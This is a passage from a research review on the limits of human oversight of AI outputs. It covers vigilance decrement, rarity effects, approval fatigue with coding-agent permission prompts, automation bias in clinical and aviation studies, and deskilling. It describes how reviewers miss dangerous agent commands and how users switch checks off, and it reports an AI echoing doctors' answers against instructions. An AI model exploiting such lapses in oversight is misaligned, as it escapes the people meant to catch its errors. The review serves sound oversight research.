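All the miss rates so far are invented. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to a decision does not alone ensure better outcomes, and many experiments support the warning. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as an operator does.

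The differences are Hedges' g values, measured in standard deviations. People and AI together beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So the AI usually helped the people, but on average, using only the better of the two would have given better results.

The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one experiment in the sample, which used the same design for two tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent, so adding people cut the AI's error rate by nearly two-thirds. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the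 AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right only 55 percent of the time and the two together 69 percent, so people introduced more errors than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

The people judging hotel reviews would have scored higher by accepting every answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a signal detection model, in which accepting answers more readily improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. But someone who accepts everything catches no errors, like the doctor who signed 1,000 orders unread. The experiments are also a poor guide to rare, serious harm, because a reviewer has far more errors to find when an AI is wrong on 27 percent of cases than when a tool is wrong on 1 percent.

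The kind of task mattered too. When people chose among fixed options, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. They did better by 0.19 when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but with only 34 results this gain could have been chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble the work people do with AI elsewhere.

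Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a proper test of reliability. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other differences between the experiments may explain this, and the researchers call for controlled trials to find out.

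## Attention during long review work

A doctor who misses 20 percent of harmful orders in the first hour of a shift may miss more in the third. Her miss rate may also rise because harmful orders are rare, or because the software has already asked her to confirm a hundred harmless ones. Psychologists and hospital researchers studied these problems long before modern AI.

### Mackworth's clock test

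During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on the work of tank crews, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

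Mackworth first published results from his "clock test" in 1948. A pointer moved in steps around a dial, and for two hours the person watching had to report the occasional double step. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly until the end. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement* and have found it in many later experiments. In most of them, the whole decline occurred within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

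The size of the decline varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reproduces results from three laboratories where signals appeared about 30 times an hour. Watchers at first detected 67 to 85 percent of the signals. By the end of the session, two groups detected slightly more than half, and the third about 75 percent.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the session, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If a hospital puts "please check carefully" above every drafted order, the reminder will probably do little to keep reviewers attentive.

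### Tired minds or wandering minds

Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at tasks that require sustained watching. Some think these tasks are hard and use up a limited supply of mental resources. Others think they demand too little, so people's minds wander or they respond without thinking.

A more demanding task should worsen the decline if the first account fully explains it, and lessen the decline if the second does. Experiments have produced both results. In 1963 Harry Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal. Jack Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Later experiments confirmed that a more demanding task can help, but only up to a fairly low level of demand.

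In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and compared people's sensitivity at the beginning and end of each session. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, by an average of 0.73 in standardised units. The size of the fall varied greatly with the kind of task. When people had to compare each flash or tone with one they remembered, the predicted fall was close to zero at the slowest pace and about 1.0 at the fastest.

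A loss of sensitivity is consistent with both depleted resources and mind wandering, since people also detect less when their minds wander. Critics have also questioned whether the loss is real. David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many tasks are so easy that people almost never report a signal that isn't there. If these people become more reluctant to report anything, they report fewer real signals, but their false alarms can hardly fall further. The usual formula then shows a loss of sensitivity even though only their threshold for reporting has changed.

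To test this, they asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included some tempting wrong answers, such as animals without four legs. When they analysed only the responses to these words and to the real targets, people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two apart. Other researchers disputed the argument, partly because it left out much of the earlier evidence. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used a different method and found all three changes at once: lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. Another team applied the same method to a large existing dataset and found no loss of sensitivity, leaving only the lapses and the threshold to explain the decline. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case.

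The disagreement matters in practice for a doctor reviewing draft orders. If her sensitivity has fallen, she may look straight at a dangerous dose and see nothing wrong. If her threshold has risen, she may feel a slight doubt and sign anyway. If her attention has lapsed, she hasn't really read the order, and a break would probably help more than a better display.

### From dials to documents

Someone who looks away misses a pointer's double step, which lasts only an instant, but a drafted order stays on the screen until the doctor deals with it. This should help, because people detect longer-lasting signals more often, at least up to about four seconds. The psychologist Donald Broadbent also concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a session when the signals stay in view.

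A document reviewer sets the pace, unlike someone watching a dial in a laboratory. The reviewer can reread a difficult passage, but a tired reviewer can also speed up, skim and finish early. A lapse at the dial lasts a few seconds, and the watcher misses only the signals that appeared in that time, whereas a reviewer can skip a whole page without noticing.

Reading for errors also differs from watching for a double step. The watcher knows exactly what a double step looks like, while an error in a contract or a program can take any form, and the reviewer may have to compare two distant passages to find it. One experiment found that performance declined over time only in tasks that needed deliberate thought, not in tasks that people had practised until they were automatic. Careful review needs deliberate thought, which gives reason to expect some decline. But laboratory figures such as Mackworth's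 10 percent don't transfer directly to an afternoon of reading code.

A stream of short approval requests resembles the clock test more closely. The requests look alike, most need no action, and a dangerous one appears without any announcement. Each request does at least wait for an answer. (A driver who supervises a car that steers itself doesn't even have that advantage.)

### The prevalence effect

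People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed this in 1969 by having people watch rows of six discs, one row every two seconds, and report any row in which one disc was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When larger discs were rarer, people reported a smaller proportion of them and also made fewer false reports. They had apparently come to need more evidence before reporting one.

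*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, made this effect widely known. Participants looked for objects in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. When targets were rare, participants missed a much larger share of them than when targets were common, and they gave up searching sooner. A reviewer who expects to find nothing wrong may likewise stop reading before reaching an error.

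Rarity may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. Angus Craig proposed that watchers start a session expecting too many signals. As they learn the true rate, they cut back their reports to match it, so they make fewer false reports but also miss more real signals. His 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this. Practice with frequent signals also seems to have a lasting benefit. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who train on frequent signals later do better than people who train on rare ones, whether the signals in the test are frequent or rare.

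This means that a more accurate AI tool can be harder to check. In the earlier example of a tool that drafts 10,000 orders a day, the unhurried doctors reject 2 percent of the good orders and 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose the developer then improves the tool until only 10 orders a day would cause harm. The doctors now see far fewer problems and become less suspicious, until they reject only 0.2 percent of the good orders. If their sensitivity, or ability to tell good orders from harmful ones, stays the same (a d′ of about 2.9), they will catch only about 51 percent of the harmful orders, down from 80 percent.

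About 5 harmful orders now reach patients each day, down from 20, but only 2 would if the miss rate had stayed the same. With a smaller improvement in the tool, patients might gain nothing. If it made half as many harmful errors and the doctors missed twice the share of them, 20 would still get through. A large enough improvement always helps, though. Even if the doctors caught nothing, only the tool's 10 harmful orders would get through, half as many as before.

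The doctors also stop fewer harmful orders for the same hours of work, about 5 a day instead of 80. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. The example leaves this out, so it may understate the rise in the miss rate.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Many hospitals have software that warns a doctor when a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. It is meant to protect, for example, a patient on warfarin whose doctor has forgotten about an interaction. But it may also warn about mild interactions, combinations the doctor chose on purpose, and the same pair of drugs every time she renews a prescription. Doctors override many of these warnings. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing many that needed no action.

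In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept a clinical system's warnings as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite this work in proposing to track whether people, as they tire, disagree less often with the AI agents they supervise.

A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are careless. If the software gives a doctor 100 warnings a day and 2 of them would prevent harm, a perfect doctor overrides 98, and a doctor who clicks through everything overrides 100. Their override rates are almost the same. So is the share of overrides that an expert would judge appropriate, at 100 percent for the first doctor and 98 percent for the second. But only the first doctor prevents the harm. To tell the two doctors apart, the hospital would have to look at how each responded to those two warnings.

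Ignoring warnings can be a sensible use of time. Suppose a doctor needs 20 seconds to consider a warning properly. If one warning in 50 prevents an injury, she spends about 17 minutes on each injury she prevents, and she should clearly read them all. If only one in 10,000 does, each prevented injury takes about 56 hours, and she would probably do more good spending that time with patients. But she can find out how useful the warnings are only by reading them, so once she stops, she won't notice if the software improves.

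A doctor who sensibly ignores nearly useless warnings will also miss an important one about warfarin. The hospital and the software's developer can do more about this than she can, because they decide which warnings appear.

### Approving what coding agents ask to do

Programmers who use AI agents now face a similar stream of requests for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

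Eric Brandwine, a distinguished engineer and vice president at Amazon Security, described this decline to The Register, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his remarks. People who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly start by doing a good job, he said, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a nurse who answers every alarm on her first day and, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. His account draws on relevant experience, but he gave no measurements, so it cannot establish how fast or how much the quality of approvals declines.

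In interviews and a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when rushed. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work rather than growing trust in the agent.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss the harm this causes, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often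 than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't guarantee care, but heavier users may simply hear about more incidents. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site.

Records of what people do are more informative. Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. As with the hospital warnings, the rate alone does not show whether users are careful. If 97 percent of the commands were safe, users who judged every command correctly would also accept 97 percent of the prompts.

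Anthropic also points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are able to say no. But people can reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach, and they have less reason to refuse a command that carries out a plan they have already accepted.

Many users stop the prompts from appearing. According to Anthropic's figures, 62 percent have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the users had approved everything automatically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little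 information for an informed decision. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, so even a user who gave the prompt full attention would not know what they were approving.

### What experienced users do

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did so in more than 40 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's study. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

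Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Stepping in only when needed may be a good use of limited attention, particularly when a programmer can easily undo a mistake, but the interruption may come after the damage. The interruption rate also doesn't count harmful actions that nobody interrupted, so it can't show whether the experienced users were safer.

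In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. The sample was 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews between them over about seven months. Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into ten equal parts. From the first part to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 percent.

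Approval of changes by human programmers in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers had not become more generous to everyone. The agents' changes had not become shorter either. The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this probably includes a longer wait in the queue, so it does not show how long anyone spent reading. Reviewers also varied a good deal around the average, with 52 percent approving more often in the second half of their reviews and 28 percent less often.

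Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That inference is not very strong, because if the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line would find fewer faults, and so approve more and comment less. The main agents in the study did all receive updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of the code's quality, so they could not calculate what share of faults reviewers missed.

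### A test with known dangers

The experiment that Anthropic published with its 97 percent figure does give a miss rate. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, a miss rate of 86.4 percent.

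The danger was visible in most of these commands. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for the prompts, blocked 89 percent of the commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest result so far to Mackworth's curve for people approving an AI's actions. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and do not show that any one person's performance declined. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The figures also do not separate the effect of a long session from the effect of rarity, since a single dangerous command among dozens of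 harmless ones is rare.

Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3 percent, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8, and an approval would lower the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11 percent. After 50 prompts, an approval would lower those odds by about 2 percent, so it would be almost no evidence that the command is safe.

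Working programmers may not do quite so badly. The testers worked in a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose. The experiment also comes from a company announcing that it would replace manual approval with its own classifier by default, so the exact numbers need independent replication before anyone relies on them. Even so, a programmer with real files at stake could be several times as careful as these testers and still miss half of the dangerous commands.

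## Automation bias in judging a machine's answer

A reviewer can read a harmful output closely and still approve it, because seeing a machine's answer changes how people judge the case. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, or to overlook problems the machine did not flag. Acting on a wrong recommendation is an *error of commission*, and missing a problem because the machine gave no warning is an *error of omission*.

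Suppose the hospital's tool drafts an order for ten times the right dose. A doctor who signs it makes an error of commission, even though the evidence against the order is on her screen. In the warfarin case, the doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking an interaction that the tool didn't mention. Reading the draft more closely may reveal the wrong dose, but not the interaction.

### The simulated-flight experiments

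The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce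 six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted it. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

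On average, these students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time. Believing that a machine makes mistakes evidently doesn't ensure that a person will look for one at the right moment. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors, and those who said it let them off-load responsibility tended to make more, but these are only correlations.

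In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs, all with the aid. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, nor did an instruction to verify every message or the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they had less attention for the instruments than a dedicated second checker would.

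Pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could show a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

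### How an answer changes the judgement

The first step is *anchoring*, in which people's judgements stay close to the first answer they see. A doctor choosing a dose herself works it out from the patient's weight and kidney function. If a tool has already proposed a dose, she may only check whether it looks reasonable, and several wrong doses could pass that check.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very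 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Right suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so the gap probably overstates how much a wrong suggestion hurts compared with no suggestion.

People may also stop looking for contrary evidence sooner once a machine has given an answer. Skitka wanted to know whether people who follow a computer's wrong instruction look at the other evidence and dismiss it, or never look. She asked 70 students to imagine a plane in which the computer reports a fire in one engine and the gauges show that the other engine is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of conditions, which included how reliable each source was. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. From this, Skitka concluded that people who followed wrong instructions in the flight simulator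 had mostly failed to look at the other evidence.

That conclusion cannot cover every case, because Dratsch's radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them when they followed wrong suggestions. Weighing two sources is also much easier in a written scenario than while steering with a joystick. In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, only one source recommended doing something. Skitka found that people often preferred to act, especially when acting carried little risk or doing nothing could be dangerous. The aid in the simulator usually prompted students to press a button, so some of their errors of commission may reflect a preference for action rather than deference to a machine.

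The clearest effect of a shortened search is more errors of omission. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without prompts and 39 percent with them. The cancers were equally visible both times. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was nothing to find.

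The wording of a language model's answer matters too. A suggested mammogram rating comes without reasons, but a chatbot gives reasons in confident prose whether its answer is right or wrong, and readers may mistake this fluency for accuracy. Columbia DBMI's account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, describes a study that Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers in plain language. Among the public, the explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when a wrong answer came with a convincing explanation.

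Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while a novice treats the explanation as part of the evidence. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which fits this account.

### Trained doctors and a chatbot with planted errors

Training in how chatbots fail might protect doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

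Three other doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those given partly wrong ones averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent.

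These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Some participants also never saw the errors, because only about 70 percent of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger than the difference between the averages.

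The doctors in this trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. It also had no group without the chatbot, so nobody knows whether doctors who received partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

The errors in that trial were scattered among good answers. A tool can also get worse overall, for example when a hospital changes its equipment and the new recordings no longer resemble the training data. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a decline.

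Researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 of them were final-year medical students. Everyone read that the AI system advising them had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. In fact, the researchers had fixed its advice in advance. It was right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a further sign that something was wrong.

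Participants with the AI's advice were right 81.5 percent of the time in the first stage and 58.3 percent in the last. The paper shows the middle two stages in a graph without stating the averages. From the second stage on, these participants did better than the AI but worse than participants who judged the same sounds without its advice.

Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with the AI in the last stage was right. A score of 58.3 percent therefore means participants accepted the AI's wrong answer almost 42 percent of the time, only slightly less often than if they had guessed at random.

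Only six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the system's accuracy had fallen from 90 percent to zero.

The procedure doesn't appear to have included feedback on the correct diagnosis, so participants could discover the decline only by trusting their own hearing over the AI. Doctors in hospitals sometimes learn how a case turned out, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn even from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

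Schlicker and colleagues caution that the participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and that a real system would rarely fall to zero accuracy within 40 cases. They also note that the decline in accuracy and the mismatched pictures coincided in the last stage, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Judging before seeing the answer

If the problem comes from seeing the machine's answer first, an obvious response is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see it. In the heart-sound trial, half of the participants listened and recorded an answer before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their minds. The researchers expected this group to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

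Participants who judged before seeing the AI's advice did about as well overall as those who saw the advice first. In the last stage, however, they were right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for those who saw the advice first. Everyone who changed an answer to match the AI in that stage replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The participants' unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four stages, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had read about a 96 percent accurate system doubted themselves when they disagreed with it. Judging first may have encouraged this doubt by showing participants every disagreement, although the trial did not test this. With only 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap in the last stage is less than twice its standard error. This is weak evidence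 that judging first does harm, but the trial gives no sign that it helps.

As expected, Xu and colleagues found that both members of the public and doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI. The university's account gives no figures for this effect.

More deference does not necessarily mean worse decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases, some with a version of GPT-4 that compared the doctor's reasoning with its own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, those who gave their own analysis first scored 82 percent, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75 percent. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis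 and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

The AI in this trial scored 87 percent on its own and its answers contained no planted errors, so a doctor who deferred to it would usually benefit. Among doctors who judged first, consulting the AI raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how the order affects a doctor's chance of catching a serious mistake, but it shows that holding back the AI's answer can have a drawback.

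It also revealed a problem with using an AI as a second opinion. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's analysis tended to follow those answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI had gone first. Such agreement may reassure a doctor even though her own answer caused it. Sending the AI only the case, and comparing the two answers afterwards, would avoid this.

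### Who defers, and on what tasks

The effect of expertise varies between studies. In Dratsch's study, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 60 points for inexperienced radiologists and about 37 points for very experienced ones. Xu's doctors resisted wrong explanations that misled the public. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no detectable difference, but fewer than a quarter of the participants were experienced doctors, so the trial was unlikely to detect one.

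Accountability may reduce automation bias, but perhaps only when people feel it themselves. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in a simulator and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may also be more inclined to feel accountable, so the result doesn't show that a hospital could make doctors as careful by telling them they are responsible.

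How easily a person can check the answer probably also matters. Sánchez contrasts AI that marks a spot on an image, which a doctor can inspect at once, with a chatbot that proposes a diagnosis, which takes much the same reasoning to check as to reach. He hypothesizes that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors in large trials of cancer screening and colonoscopy but not in a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

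Automation bias can't be the main reason for that result, since doctors who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 92 percent. The doctors in the study may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The same doctors could also trust good answers too little and bad ones too much. In the first stage of the heart-sound trial, participants would have scored 90 percent by following the AI every time, but they scored only 81.5 percent.

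People show some of this deference to human experts too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A nurse who trusts a signed order makes the same kind of judgement about the doctor who signed it.

### Error rates in everyday use

A person who follows a machine too readily can still do better with it than without it. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it was right and about 6 fewer on those where it failed.

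The students would have been better off without the aid if each error it caused did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each error it prevented.

The best evidence that AI advice can help in practice comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readers, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. They may well have overlooked some cancers that the AI did not flag, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did. But cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), so any such losses did not outweigh the gains.

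The evidence of harm is much thinner. Sánchez classes the experiments by Dratsch and Qazi, and the eye-tracking study, as signals that need confirmation, because each is small or limited by its design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats the evidence that AI tools encourage automation bias as early. Sánchez warns against taking this as reassurance, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and rarely make them large enough to detect harms.

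Experiments with planted errors also exaggerate how often people will meet a wrong answer. The suggestions were wrong for 30 percent of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set and for half of the cases in one arm of Qazi's trial. At Dratsch's rate, very experienced radiologists would be right about 71 percent of the time. If only 2 percent of the suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, they would be right about 82 percent of the time.

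Such experiments include a larger share of harmful outputs than doctors see in practice. A hospital whose tool is wrong about one order in a hundred could have far fewer injuries than the experiments suggest, even if its doctors are just as likely to sign each harmful order. But the experiments don't necessarily overstate how likely doctors are to miss a harmful order. Doctors may be more careful with real patients than in a laboratory exercise, but they also have less time, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

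## How reliance on AI weakens the reviewer's skill

A doctor who learned to prescribe before her hospital had a drafting tool can compare each draft with what she would have ordered herself. If the tool writes every routine order, she gets less practice at deciding what to order, and a colleague who starts next year may get almost no practice. *Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do, and therefore to judge, a task that a machine has taken over. Deskilling could raise the miss rate over months or years, even among reviewers who are rested, attentive and willing to disagree with the machine.

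### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic version of this argument for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She explains that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

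An operator who only monitors a process loses the practice needed to take it over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because people learn how an industrial plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results.

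Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency cannot prepare this way.

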